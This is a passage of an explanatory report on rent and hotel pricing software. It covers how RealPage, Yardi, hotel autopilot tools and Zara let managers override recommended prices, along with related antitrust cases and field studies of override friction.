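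The Department also alleges a motive that puts the vendor's interest at odds with the individual client's. RealPage's vice president of revenue management advisory services said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing with one another, and that if enough of them used the software they would probably "move in unison." If a landlord cuts rent and draws renters from another building, that landlord may gain while RealPage's clients as a group lose. An advisor who argued against the cut might be giving the landlord bad advice. The quotation shows how a senior executive thought about the product, but not whether any particular advisor argued against a cut for that reason.

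### What an advisor can catch

A landlord may have good reasons to pay someone to question its managers. Property managers deal with residents who are angry about rent increases, and their work is easier when the building is full, but the owner bears the lost revenue when rents are kept low. One client told RealPage that it valued the advisors because they stopped property managers from acting on emotion. RealPage said its software curbed the instincts, in a weak market, to cut rents dramatically or to refuse to cut them while apartments sit empty. An advisor who curbed both instincts would sometimes have argued for lower rents.

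Advisors can also catch simple mistakes. A manager who types $1,180 instead of $1,810 underprices the apartment by $630 a month, and an advisor who reviews the price within the hour will probably notice. Because advisors know the model, they may also be able to answer a manager's questions or correct an error in the software's data, such as the wrong number of vacant apartments.

### A review that starts with a rejection

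RealPage's manager called the advisors part of a system of "checks and balances." In the Department's account, however, the checking began when a property manager disagreed with the software. The advisor handled every price and could in principle have questioned those the property manager accepted. But when she accepted the software's price, there was no dispute to send to her boss.

An invented example shows the effect. Of 100 recommendations, 80 are good and 20 are bad. The manager rejects 12 of the bad ones and, by mistake, eight of the good ones. The advisor reviews only her 20 rejections and judges three out of four correctly. His decision always stands.

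| | Before the advisor's review | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations rejected | 8 | 2 |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 8 | 11 |
| Total mistakes | 16 | 13 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 89% |

The review is worth having because it removes three mistakes overall, even though it lets three more bad recommendations through. Acceptance rises even though this advisor is honest, fairly skilled and has no stake in the result, because a review of rejections can only change decisions from rejection to acceptance. Replacing RealPage's employee with an independent advisor would not change that.

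If the same advisor instead reviewed 20 accepted prices chosen at random, about two would be bad. He would catch one or two of them but wrongly overturn four or five good prices, leaving more mistakes than before. Reviewing rejections is a better use of his time because this manager's mistakes are concentrated there. To check acceptances usefully, he would have to pick the ones most likely to be wrong, such as large increases on floor plans that have gone weeks without an application. He could also call a manager who had accepted every price for a month, as RealPage's own warning about complete agreement would seem to suggest.

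Reviewing rejections can also improve the software. According to the job-board advert, advisors recommend changes to the model's settings, so if five managers object to the same kind of increase, an advisor might adjust the settings instead of overruling all five. But this depends on managers continuing to object, because an advisor won't learn of the problem from a manager who has learned to accept increases to avoid the call to her boss.

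## Yardi's override permissions and exceptions reports

Yardi Systems, a California property-software company, sells Revenue IQ, which competes with RealPage's pricing software. Yardi launched it in 2011 as RENTmaximizer and renamed it around March 2021. RealPage let property managers reject a price, but they had to write a reason and might have to argue about it. Renters suing Yardi describe a stricter system in which most of a landlord's staff can't reject a price at all.

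The *Class Action Complaint* in *Mach v. Yardi Systems* (2024) contains the fullest description of Yardi's override permissions and exceptions reports. Two renters, Victor Mach of Oakland and Chelesea Stephney of Sacramento, filed it in a California state court against Yardi and five property companies. Yardi won the case in October 2025 without a trial, and the court did not test the renters' allegations about overrides.

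### Who could change a rent

Suppose 4C's landlord uses Revenue IQ. A renter tours the apartment with a leasing agent, who then sends him to an online portal, typically Yardi's RentCafe. The portal shows a grid of rents by move-in date and lease length, and he picks one. According to the Mach renters, these rents come straight from the software and the agent can't change them. If he offers to sign today for $30 less, she has to refuse or find someone who can approve it.

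The renters allege that Yardi required each landlord to leave all override decisions to one senior person, such as an executive or a director. The landlord chose this person in consultation with a Yardi representative. To override a price, this person had to fill in three separate fields stating who had requested the override, when and why. The software would not continue until all three were complete.

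The renters don't mention anyone having to approve a price before it reached the portal. By their account, the portal would show the recommended rent if nobody acted. Renters in a separate federal case in Washington State made a less absolute claim, alleging that landlords "can—and are encouraged to—automatically adopt" the recommendation, which implies that they could also choose not to. R.D. Merrill Real Estate Holdings' *Defendant Pillar's Answer to Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2025) reproduces this allegation and denies it. But Pillar, the landlord, mostly answered that Yardi's documents speak for themselves or that it lacked the knowledge to respond, so the denial reveals little about how Pillar set its rents.

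The Mach renters cite a Yardi manual from another landlord, Towne Properties, as evidence that agents had no control. In the manual's example, one apartment's rent ranges from $1,063 to $1,160 a month. The agent enters a move-in date and a lease length, and the software fills in the "best price." According to the manual, the step for concessions "will always be empty," and agents should click Next. The manual also says that "property pricing is controlled by Revenue Management." The renters take "Revenue Management" to mean the software, but it could also mean a department at Towne.

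The manual is good evidence that leasing agents at one landlord could not set rents or offer discounts at that step. The passages the renters cite cover the agent's part of the process, so they don't establish what a director had to fill in. The product page for Yardi's *Revenue IQ* shows dashboards and mentions adjustable pricing settings, but it doesn't show an override screen either.

### The exceptions report and the weekly call

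Filling in three fields might take the director a minute or two, and the follow-up may have mattered more. The renters allege that the software tracked every requested override and compiled an "exceptions report," which they compare to a "nanny cam." Yardi also assigned each landlord a revenue manager, its version of RealPage's pricing advisor, who called every week. If the report showed repeated overrides, the revenue manager used the call to explain how much "economic occupancy" the landlord had lost.

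Economic occupancy usually means the rent a building collects as a share of what it would collect if every apartment were rented at full price. Suppose a building has 100 apartments and the software recommends $1,800 for each, so the full rent is $180,000. With 95 apartments rented at that price, economic occupancy is 95 percent. If the director overrides the rent to $1,750 and fills 97 apartments, the building collects $169,750. Economic occupancy falls to 94.3 percent, although two more apartments are occupied.

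The revenue manager would be right to object if 95 apartments would have rented at $1,800. If only 93 would have, the building would have collected $167,400 a month, and the override earned the landlord an extra $2,350. The revenue manager can't tell which is true from a list of overrides. To make the call useful, the manager would need evidence of how many apartments would have rented at the recommended price.

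The renters have better evidence for the calls than for the report. In a 2018 interview, an executive at the company now called Balaciano Group listed the weekly call among his favorite things about RENTmaximizer. Adam Goldfarb, a vice president at Manco Abbott, said in a press release that when staff or owners questioned a rate, Yardi's expert could "dig deeper to support our pricing." Both companies were defendants, but both men were praising the service, so clients may well have wanted the calls. Goldfarb's remark also suggests he expected the expert to defend a questioned price, since he doesn't mention the expert agreeing that one was wrong.

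For the three mandatory fields and the exceptions report, the renters cite no document at all.

### Were overrides possible?

The renters contradict themselves on whether overrides are possible. After describing the three fields in paragraph 57, they conclude that landlords "could not, and do not, approve an override." In paragraph 59 they call overrides "possible" but "exceedingly rare."

The second version is more plausible. If the software stops the director only until he fills in the fields, he can then proceed. An exceptions report showing repeated overrides would also be pointless if nobody could make any. Elsewhere the renters allege that landlords almost never overrode prices, "especially for new leases," which suggests that overrides were somewhat more common on renewals.

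They give no figure for how rare overrides were. Maryland's attorney general also called overrides "exceedingly rare" at RealPage, yet RealPage's clients accepted fewer than half of its recommendations on average. Yardi's clients may have behaved differently, but the phrase alone doesn't establish how often they overrode its recommendations.

### Yardi's account

Yardi (2023) described the software in response to the Washington suit, five months before Mach and Stephney filed theirs. Yardi said that Revenue IQ does not "mandate" any rent or price increase and regularly moves prices up and down. It added that many clients use the software to keep their buildings steadily occupied rather than to raise rents. Clients can adjust more than 200 settings, choose which properties to compare themselves with, or have the software use only their own data.

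All of this could be true of software that also made overrides difficult. A director who thinks rents are too high across the city can change the settings to favor occupancy, and the software will then recommend lower rents, leaving him no overrides to explain. But settings are poorly suited to a problem like scaffolding outside 4C's windows, which calls for changing one price for a few weeks. Yardi doesn't explain in its statement which of a landlord's employees can change the settings. If only the director can, the property manager still has to ask him to do it.

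Yardi's point about price decreases matters for renters because locked prices, like auto-accept, would apply recommended cuts as well as increases. Yardi gives no figures for how often its software recommended each, so its statement doesn't show whether the locks helped or hurt renters.

### What the California court decided

In October 2024 the two sides in the Mach case agreed to limit the first phase of discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, to whether and how Yardi's software used one client's data to recommend rents to another. Yardi produced its source code.

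A year later Judge Michael Markman granted summary judgment, finding no factual dispute that required a trial. Markman's order (2025) relied heavily on the code, which showed that Revenue IQ could not use the rents one client entered to recommend prices to another. The software could draw on rents at comparable properties, but the user chose those properties, typically three to five for each type of apartment. Yardi's agents gathered some of the rents by phoning landlords and posing as renters. Markman considered this the opposite of the data-sharing deal the renters had alleged, since the landlords hadn't agreed to give Yardi the information. According to Inside Class Actions, this was the first algorithmic price-fixing case decided at summary judgment.

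The renters had also argued that landlords broke the law by jointly adopting the same pricing software, whatever data it used. The alleged limits on overrides could have mattered to this argument because the renters claimed in their complaint that each landlord knew its competitors faced the same restrictions and could therefore trust them not to undercut it.

Markman rejected this argument too. He cited *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals ruling on hotel software, and noted that a business may follow recommendations closely because it trusts them or wants to save work. Competitors who agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations would be breaking the law, but the only agreement in evidence was each landlord's software license with Yardi, and he found nothing connecting the landlords to one another.

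The judge made no finding on who could override a price, what they had to write down, or what Yardi's revenue managers said on the phone. The first phase of discovery didn't cover those questions. His reasoning suggests that a vendor's pressure on one client would not prove the conspiracy the renters alleged unless they connected it to an agreement among landlords.

Yardi (2025) called the ruling "a complete victory on the merits," which is fair, since it disposed of every claim. Yardi also said it had proved that its software "is not and cannot be a vehicle for unlawful price fixing." That goes further than Markman, who ruled on the evidence in front of him and acknowledged that competitors could still collude by agreeing to obey a vendor's recommendations.

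### The case in Washington

The Washington case, *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, is still going. Multifamily Dive reported that the defendants sought dismissal by arguing that ten property companies had independently decided to license the same product. Judge Robert Lasnik refused in December 2024. According to the law firm WSGR, he concluded that the renters had adequately alleged an agreement among landlords to share data, use the software and implement its recommendations. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so he did not decide whether landlords had done any of this.

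WSGR drew up a list of questions for companies that buy or sell pricing software. Two of them concern whether users accept the recommended price most or all of the time and whether anyone encourages or enforces its adoption. The firm suggests that a company consider talking to an antitrust lawyer if it answers yes to either.

After its win in California, Yardi also asked the Washington court for summary judgment. It again relied on its source code, according to the timeline in Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*. *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* (Monterose, 2026) reports that the renters first wanted more evidence about how Yardi's employees had allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents.

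A federal judge has since largely denied Yardi's motion and allowed the renters to seek evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*. The main arguments remain open until more facts are available. If the renters obtain landlords' exceptions reports and records of the weekly calls, a court could see how often directors overrode prices and how Yardi responded. The renters may have fewer landlords in the case to ask, because the court dismissed ten out-of-state defendants in March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, as Bloomberg's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026) reported.

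### What FPI promised

The landlord FPI Management has already agreed to limit the kind of pricing software it uses. It runs more than 165,000 apartments in 23 states and managed the buildings where Mach and Stephney lived. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $2.8 million, less than $17 for each apartment it manages, to settle the Washington claims against it. FPI denied wrongdoing but promised to help the renters with evidence against the other defendants.

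FPI Management also pledged that for three years after the settlement's approval it would not use software that requires it to follow rent recommendations at a set frequency. This wording comes from a Reuters report summarized in PYMNTS's *Landlord FPI Settles Lawsuit Over Pricing Algorithm With $2.8 Million Deal* (2025). A judge preliminarily approved the deal that October, according to MLex's *FPI Management gets preliminary nod for $2.8 million US rent-fixing settlement* (2025).

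A "set frequency" presumably means a quota, such as a rule that FPI must accept 80 percent of recommendations. The Mach renters describe locked screens, a form and a weekly call in Yardi's override process, but no quota. Software with all three features could still leave FPI formally free to override every price, so the pledge, as reported, may allow the design the renters complained about. A rule against persuasive phone calls would be harder to write than one against quotas, which are easy to identify.

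### Permission compared with effort

RealPage's alleged design controlled overrides through the effort they required, while Yardi's relied mainly on permissions. The earlier example of a property manager who doubts six of her thirty recommendations illustrates the difference.

When each rejection takes her four minutes, she acts on four of the six doubts. Now suppose her landlord has 20 buildings, each with the same number of recommendations and doubts, and only one director can override the recommendations. If he needs four minutes to hear out each doubt and complete the form, he would need eight hours to handle all 120 doubts, but he has only one hour.

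| | Any manager may override | Only the director may override |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts that lead to an override | 80 of 120 | At most 15 of 120 |
| Time spent on overrides | 16 minutes per manager | 1 hour for the director |
| Recommendations that stand | 520 of 600 (87%) | At least 585 of 600 (97.5%) |

Under the second arrangement, the records would show almost complete acceptance, even though the managers disagree with one price in five. A busy director could be enough to cause this, because managers who rarely get through to him may stop trying. If many of their doubts had the same cause, he could do better by changing a setting, but he would have to hear enough of them to notice the pattern.

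Requiring a director's permission can stop a confident but mistaken manager who would simply fill out a four-minute form, because she has to convince someone who may have seen the same mistake at other buildings. But a manager who is right can always complete the form and override the price, while under the permission system 4C stays at $1,836 if the director is on vacation or doesn't believe her.

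The director also knows less about the apartment than the leasing agent, who may have heard from several people on tours that the bedroom is too dark. He learns this only if someone tells him. If the "who" field records the person who asked for the override, he can at least ask that person questions. If it records only his own name, the landlord loses track of where the information came from.

### When restricting site staff is ordinary management

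Most shops don't let cashiers change prices, and landlords have similar reasons to restrict leasing agents. Agents on a percentage commission lose little by discounting. If they can set rents freely, they may also offer better rents to applicants they like, which is unfair and could expose the landlord to discrimination claims. Preventing agents from changing the price is normal as long as someone else on the landlord's staff can change it and has time to listen to them.

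The alleged monitoring of the director is less common, because a company that reviews its executives' pricing decisions would normally do so itself. According to the renters, the person questioning the director's overrides works for the company that supplied the prices. RealPage's advisors could take a dispute to a property manager's supervisor, whereas Yardi's revenue managers allegedly dealt with senior people directly. A director may find a revenue manager's call useful, as the executive at Balaciano did, and he can ignore the advice if his employer is happy with his results. The advice would be harder to ignore if his employer had accepted the revenue manager's calculation of what his overrides cost.

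It also matters who chose the restriction. If a landlord can give every property manager override rights without asking Yardi, then giving them only to the director is the landlord's own policy. The Mach renters allege that Yardi required the structure and that it worked in much the same way at every landlord they sued, although they concede that it could "vary at the margins." Yardi's 200 settings may include control over who can override. A list of who has override rights at each landlord, with a record of who could add names to it, would settle much of this disagreement.

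## Hotel systems that publish rates without approval

Hotels often let software publish prices without anyone's approval, using a feature most vendors call autopilot. It resembles RealPage's auto-accept, but it may cover thousands of prices at once and change them several times a day.

### More prices than anyone can approve

The property manager in the earlier examples had thirty recommendations to review each morning. A hotel has far more because it sells each night separately, often a year or more ahead. Duetto advertises that its hotel-pricing software can price room types, customer groups, dates and booking channels independently. A hotel with five room types and two customer groups that takes bookings for the next 365 nights has 3,650 prices. A manager who spent four seconds reading each one would need about four hours.

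By then many of the recommendations could be out of date. RevControl, another vendor, calculates new ones up to four times an hour. Klaus Kohlmayr of the vendor IDeaS told PhocusWire (2025) that his company's software handles about 5 million decisions a year for the average hotel, or nearly ten a minute. That figure includes decisions about room inventory, so the number of price changes must be lower.

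A single wrong price also costs a hotel less than it costs a landlord. If the software underprices an apartment by $50 a month, the landlord loses $600 over a one-year lease. If it underprices a hotel room by $50, the hotel loses $50 on one night, and the next update may correct the price before anyone else books. A wrong setting is a bigger danger for a hotel because it can misprice hundreds of nights at once.

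### From an accept button to autopilot

Atomize, a pricing program owned by the hotel-software company Mews, can either wait for a manager's approval or publish prices automatically. When approval is required, the calendar shows recommended prices in blue with the current price in grey below, and the manager can accept one, several or all of them. If she ignores a recommendation, the current price stays and, unlike RealPage's clients, she doesn't have to explain why. If she overrides several dates together, an optional box for a note appears.

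Bulk approval can be quick. In Duetto's *Product Update*, apparently from late 2022, a revenue manager at Playa Hotels & Resorts praised a new screen because he only had to accept the recommendation, saying, "I optimize in three minutes or less." At four seconds each, he could read 45 prices in three minutes. He may have been checking only the unusual ones, which is sensible if the software identifies them well.

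With Autopilot on, Atomize accepts every recommendation for up to 730 days ahead, within the minimum and maximum prices the hotel has set. The manager can exclude the next 3, 7 or 30 days, or a particular period such as a festival, and price those nights herself. Mews says that Autopilot automates pricing for 70 percent of Atomize's users. That figure doesn't show how many nights those users exclude.

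Other vendors let hotels divide the work differently. In RevControl's hybrid mode, a manager might price the next 15 days by hand and leave the other 350 to the software. RevControl also has an "out of office" mode, which publishes recommendations without approval while the manager is away. Duetto lets hotels choose which customer groups run on its version of autopilot, and when. In Prostay's *Automated pricing*, updated in August 2026, the hotel decides which pricing strategies can change rates directly and which need approval first.

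Most of these limits restrict the price itself, while RealPage's restricted the size of the change. If a hotel sets a minimum of €80 and a maximum of €300, a room could go from €90 to €280 in a single update without breaking either limit. RateBoard offers an optional cap on how far a price may move from the hotel's base rate. This is closer to RealPage's approach but doesn't limit how quickly the price can change.

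Changing a limit can itself publish a price. If a room costs €50 and the manager raises the minimum to €60, Atomize sets the price to €60. Cloudbeds, a hotel-software company, warns customers in *How to use the AI Autopilot feature* to check new limits before saving them, because a mistake can send unwanted rates to the hotel's booking system at the next update. Cloudbeds also lets hotels block very small price changes, which can leave a price outside a new limit. If the smallest allowed change is €5 and the manager raises the minimum from €95 to €100, a room priced at €98 may stay at €98.

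Some vendors have made overrides quicker. Cendyn's Guestrev software, which serves casino hotels, fills in recommended prices automatically. When a manager overrides the rate for individual travelers, the software also updates the rates linked to that one. IDeaS announced in *Improvements & Innovations* (2025) that its software would no longer recalculate the whole booking period after changes that were only price overrides, so users could make further changes sooner. Waiting for the software is also override friction, but it is easy to overlook because it involves no form or supervisor.

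### Starting settings and pinned rates

A hotel manager who wants a particular price on a particular night can pin it, which stops the software from changing it. The rules for doing this, and for undoing it, differ between programs:

| Program | Autopilot at the start | How to pin a rate | How to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomize (Mews) | Not stated | Enter a price | Remove the override, which accepts and publishes the recommendation |
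| Cloudbeds, older interface | Off until the hotel selects it | Enter a price, accept a recommendation or lock the rate | Click the padlock and confirm |
| Hotelitix's *Manage rates* | On | Use manual override mode | Click the recommended rate's checkbox twice |

Hotelitix is a small vendor and its guide is about six years old, so its starting setting is weak evidence of what the industry does today. Cloudbeds recommends leaving its autopilot off for the first 7 to 14 days while the hotel reviews recommendations by hand and adjusts its limits. Two weeks is enough to catch absurd prices, but not to learn whether rooms for stays three months away would sell at the recommended rates. Some RateBoard licenses don't include autopilot, so customers with those licenses have to approve every price.

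Accepting a recommended rate can have opposite effects in different programs. In Cloudbeds, it pins the price at that rate, and the software stops updating it. In Atomize, it releases a pinned price. In Hotelitix, one click on the checkbox accepts the recommended rate and keeps the room under manual control, while a second click returns it to automatic pricing. A manager who moves from one program to another could easily freeze a rate she meant to leave to the software, or release one she meant to keep fixed.

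Atomize also makes it slightly awkward to withdraw an override. When a manager removes her fixed price, the software publishes its current recommendation rather than restoring the previous price. If she disagrees with the recommendation too, she has to enter another fixed price. Mews uses the same rule in the pricing tool built into its main hotel program.

A manager can overrule Atomize by setting a fixed price, which overrides every other pricing control, including the hotel's own minimum and maximum. If she types €30 instead of €300, the minimum price won't stop the mistake, although it would have stopped a recommendation of €30.

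Neither Mews nor Cloudbeds describes a pin that expires after a set time, and Atomize keeps a fixed price until somebody removes it. A pin no longer matters once the night has passed, but the hotel may have set it many months before. Suppose a manager in January pins a Saturday in June at €180 because of a conference. In March the organizers cancel the conference, and the software would now charge €140. Unless someone remembers to remove the pin, the price stays at €180 until June.

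If the pin expired after thirty days, software with no record of the conference would cut the price even though the conference was still going ahead. Marking pinned dates is a compromise. Atomize shows them with orange icons, and Mews's built-in tool can list all the dates with fixed prices. Both depend on a manager checking those dates, but her price stays in place if she is too busy to do so.

Some in the industry prefer that managers correct the software's assumptions rather than its prices. *Sharpen Your Pricing Skills* (2025), a training session from the hotel sales and marketing association HSMAI, calls changing the demand forecast or events list an "input override" and changing the price itself an "output override." It describes input overrides as more sustainable and output overrides as a short-term fix that often results from overconfidence. In its example, the software recommends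 $215 for a holiday weekend that sold out at $249 the year before, and the revenue manager enters $245.

Raising the forecast for that weekend, instead of pinning the price at $245, would let the software keep adjusting the price as bookings arrive. It could also correct the prices of other room types. But the manager knows what price she wants and would have to guess which forecast produces it. If she trusts last year's result and doubts the software's calculation, changing the forecast is an indirect fix.

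Hotel chains also monitor overrides. Marriott's *One Yield version 2 Update* (2018) told hotels that frequent overrides made their demand forecasts less accurate, and that they should override only with specific knowledge, such as a new event, "or within reason." Companies running franchised hotels could check on a dashboard how often their hotels made overrides. HSMAI says that some hotels have performance measures for overrides but many don't. A measure that only counts overrides would penalize managers equally whether their overrides improved prices or made them worse.

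### Nine hotels that waited for a click

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023; published in *Management Science* in January 2026) provides the best evidence on what approval costs a hotel. In the hotels studied, the old price stayed in place until a manager changed it.

An unnamed European vendor supplied almost 6 million daily records of recommended and actual prices, along with about 60,000 bookings. The records covered nine family-run hotels over about 14 months. Eight of the hotels were in resorts, and each had around 50 rooms. Managers spent only a small part of their week on pricing. They could copy a set of recommendations with one click, but to enter their own prices they had to open another screen and type them one by one.

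For their main analysis, Garcia and colleagues kept the roughly 2 million records in which the hotel's price started out equal to the recommendation, so any later difference came from a change to one or the other. On average, the recommendation changed every seven days, but the manager changed the price only every 35 days. One hotel made 47 percent of its price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays. The researchers plotted both price and recommendation changes for the two largest hotels, and the recommendations there did not follow the managers' weekly routines.

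When managers did change a price, they chose exactly the recommended price 84 percent of the time. That rose to 95 percent when the recommendation had moved by more than 10 percent. Garcia and colleagues attribute this difference to how busy managers are. In their explanation, managers notice large changes even on busy days, when they only have time to accept the recommendation, but notice small changes only on quiet days, when they also have time to work out their own price.

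When managers entered their own prices, they followed the recommendations only partly, changing the price by an average of 0.72 percent in the same direction for each 1 percent change in the recommendation.

### Why a vendor might exaggerate

To explain these habits, Garcia and colleagues built a model in which a hotel's profit depends on how far its price p is from the best possible price p*:

profit = Π₀ − η(p − p*)², where p* = x + y + z

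All prices are percentage changes since the last update. Π₀ is the profit at the best price, and η measures how quickly profit falls as the price moves away from it. The vendor's data reveal x. The manager learns y once she starts thinking about the price, for example that the hotel's chef is on leave. She learns z only if she thinks for longer.

The manager first sees the current price and the recommendation without any effort. She can leave the price alone or spend effort c₁ to consider it and learn y. She can then copy the recommendation or spend further effort c₂ to learn z and enter her own price. Both c₁ and c₂ vary from day to day because she is sometimes busier.

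In the model, the vendor wants the hotel to make money, since it uses its clients' results to attract new clients. But the burden of updating prices falls on the manager, so the vendor wants her to do it more often than she finds worthwhile. It can get her attention by recommending a bigger change than its data support. The researchers estimated that the vendor's recommended changes were 1.2 times as large as its data supported.

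Suppose a room costs €100 and the vendor's data suggest a price of €105. The vendor recommends €106. If the manager copies that price, she charges €1 more than the data support. If she has time to enter her own price, she allows for the exaggeration, starts from about €105 and adjusts for what she knows. The vendor also exaggerates cuts, recommending €94 when its data suggest €95. It exaggerates only up to the point where the harm from copied mistakes would outweigh the benefit of more frequent updates.

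The model's estimate of the exaggeration is lower than the figure of about 1.39 that the managers' 0.72 percent response might suggest. This is because managers tend to enter their own price when they know something that contradicts the recommendation, which weakens the link between the two prices even if the vendor is honest. For individual hotels, the paper's introduction gives a range of 1.05 to 1.5, but its table of estimates implies 1.08 to 1.67.

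Garcia and colleagues found no sign that the vendor favored higher prices. Managers were about equally likely to copy increases and decreases, and recommended prices were on average close to those hotels charged. The conflict here therefore comes only from the manager's limited time, whereas RealPage allegedly had an interest in high rents.

The evidence for exaggeration is indirect. The researchers couldn't inspect the vendor's algorithm, and they assumed that managers correctly guess how much it exaggerates. A manager who dislikes large price changes, and makes each one a little smaller than recommended, might leave similar records even if none of the recommendations were exaggerated. The researchers observed the infrequent updates directly, so that finding doesn't depend on the assumption.

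### What the delay costs

Garcia and colleagues then compared manager approval with full automation, measuring both against what the hotel would lose if it never changed its prices. Approval reduced that loss by 1 to 3 percent, before counting the manager's effort. Automation would reduce it by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel.

These percentages are shares of the loss from frozen prices, not of revenue. If frozen prices would cost a hotel €50,000 a year, approval would save it between €500 and €1,500, and automation between €2,000 and €18,000. About 80 percent of the gain from automation comes from changing prices more often. The rest comes equally from ending the exaggeration and from processing the vendor's information without using the manager's time.

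Most of the loss remains even with full automation, because the software doesn't have the manager's information. In the model, the share that remains is

(σ²_y + σ²_z) / (σ²_x + σ²_y + σ²_z)

where each σ² measures how much that piece of information varies. At the hotel that would gain most from automation, 64 percent of the loss remains. At the one that would gain least, 96 percent does. The managers could in principle have set much better prices than the software, but they rarely had time to.

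The researchers compared managers who approve every change with software that publishes changes without approval. They mention that some vendors publish changes within a set range and ask for approval outside it, but they did not estimate how well that approach or autopilot with pins works. Autopilot with pins might do better than either extreme, because the software could keep most prices up to date while the manager focused her limited time on the nights she knows something about.

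The comparison also depends on who does the pricing. In another simulation, approval did better than automation when managers had a lot of useful information and were often free to use it. A casino hotel with a full-time pricing team may be closer to that case than to a family hotel in a resort.

### The same friction in the opposite direction

Suppose a room costs €100 and the software recommends €120. The manager would choose €110 if she had five minutes to think about it, but she doesn't have the time. If the software waits for approval, the room stays at €100, which she would consider €10 too low. If it publishes automatically, the price rises to €120, which is €10 too high. Her opinion and the time she would need are the same in both cases, so the default determines the price.

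The effect on a hotel's records can be much larger. Suppose the software makes 100 new recommendations and the manager has time to look at 20. She agrees with 17 and enters her own price for three:

| Price that guests see | Software waits for approval | Software publishes automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended price | 17 | 97 |
| Manager's own price | 3 | 3 |
| Old price | 80 | 0 |

The acceptance rate is 17 percent in one hotel and 97 percent in the other, although the manager made the same 20 decisions in both. Cendyn advertises Guestrev with "a 90% rate acceptance". Without a definition, that figure can't show that revenue managers agree with nine prices out of ten. Some of those prices may have been published because nobody reviewed them.

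Which arrangement makes more money depends on the 80 recommendations she never read. Suppose 70 of them would each earn the hotel €5 more than the old price, and the other ten would each earn it €20 less. Automatic publishing gains €350 and loses €200, so the hotel is €150 ahead. If the ten bad ones each earned €40 less, it would be €50 behind. Easier overrides would help both hotels, since the manager could check more prices in the same time. Easier approval, for instance through an "accept all" button, helps only the first hotel, and only if the unread recommendations would earn more on average than the old prices.

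### Las Vegas hotels and their own judgment

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests alleged that several large Las Vegas hotels fixed prices by licensing and using the same Cendyn software. On appeal, the guests dropped a claim that the hotels had agreed with one another to adopt the software or be bound by its recommendations, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing* (2025).

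The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the hotels in August 2025. It reasoned that the licenses concerned the software and did not set room prices. Without an agreement among themselves or a contract requiring them to adopt the recommendations, the hotels could still price rooms "in accordance with their own judgment" (quoted in Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims*, 2025). Judge Markman later cited the decision in ruling for Yardi.

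On this reasoning, an autopilot that a hotel chose and can switch off would probably still count as the hotel's own judgment, even if nobody there looks at the prices. A contract that required the hotel to leave it on would be harder to defend. The full appeals court refused to reconsider the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in April 2026, Law360 reported.

A court also dismissed a hotel case over Cendyn's software in Atlantic City in 2024, and another dismissed one over IDeaS's software in July 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic Collusion Theories Check Out Time* (2025), those courts saw too little connection between licensing the software and higher prices, particularly when guests did not allege that the software used competitors' confidential data.

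## Field trials of manager overrides in retail and business-to-business pricing

How much friction software should add to rejecting a recommended price depends on whether people's own prices do better than the ones they reject. Requiring a written reason may be worth a manager's time if her overrides mostly lose money, but if they mostly make money, it wastes her time and discourages good decisions. A log of overrides can't settle this because it doesn't record what would have happened at the recommended price. A company can find out by randomly choosing which overrides to allow and which to block.

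A few retailers have run field trials of manager price overrides, with conflicting results. Overrides cut profitability by 5.77 percent in one trial and raised it by 4.92 percent in another, although both companies sold car parts.

### Why Zara's managers cut prices early

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied software that recommends clearance prices at the Spanish fashion chain Zara. They didn't run a randomized trial, but their data help explain why people override recommendations. Each week of a sale, one manager per country decided how far to mark down each category, a set of similar garments sharing a price. The software recommended the prices predicted to bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Because managers' pay depended on revenue, Zara expected them to follow the recommendations.

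In the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores charged exactly the recommended price 61.0 percent of the time. Managers at franchises, which were free to ignore the software, charged it 46.4 percent of the time. Most of Zara's overrides were below the recommended price. Franchise managers went below it in 38.5 percent of cases and above it in 15.1 percent. RealPage counted any price within 1 percent of the recommendation as accepted, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Zara's.

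Before Zara introduced the software, managers usually cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and they seem to have kept doing so. Each extra week that the stock would last made an override about one percentage point more likely. A manager with 100 shirts that normally cost €20 each might sell all of them at €8, for €800, or 80 of them at €12, for €960. The higher price brings in more money but leaves 20 percent of the stock unsold. Managers saw the share of stock sold in their weekly reports and usually aimed for at least 90 percent.

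Overriding could also save work. Under Zara's rules, two categories that reached the same price had to stay together for the rest of the sale. If a manager cut the €19.95 tops to €14.95, they joined the tops already at that price, and he had one price to set each week instead of two. In countries with Zara's own stores, each additional category made overrides 2.6 percentage points more likely. Franchise managers became slightly less likely to override as the number of categories grew, though the evidence is weaker. Rejecting a price always took extra time in the earlier apartment examples, but here it could save time for weeks, so having to fill in a short form might not have discouraged it.

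Zara changed what the screen displayed instead of adding friction. In 2011 it began to show clearance revenue as a percentage of what the stock would have earned at regular prices. In the shirt example, managers would see 40 for the deeper cut and 48 for the smaller one. Showing the percentage had no significant effect on how often they followed the software. A year later Zara added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and the share of recommendations that franchises followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store countries. Managers may have needed last year's figure, such as 43, to judge whether 48 was a good result.

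The estimate is rough because every country got the new screen at once, and the managers for company-owned stores, who served as the comparison group, had helped to design it. Adherence rose by 15.3 points at the franchises that had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 points at those that had followed it most. Some of that change would have happened anyway, because extreme results tend to move back towards the average. Revenue also improved between the 2010 and 2013 winter sales, but much else could have changed at Zara in three years.

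### Correcting a decision or correcting a forecast

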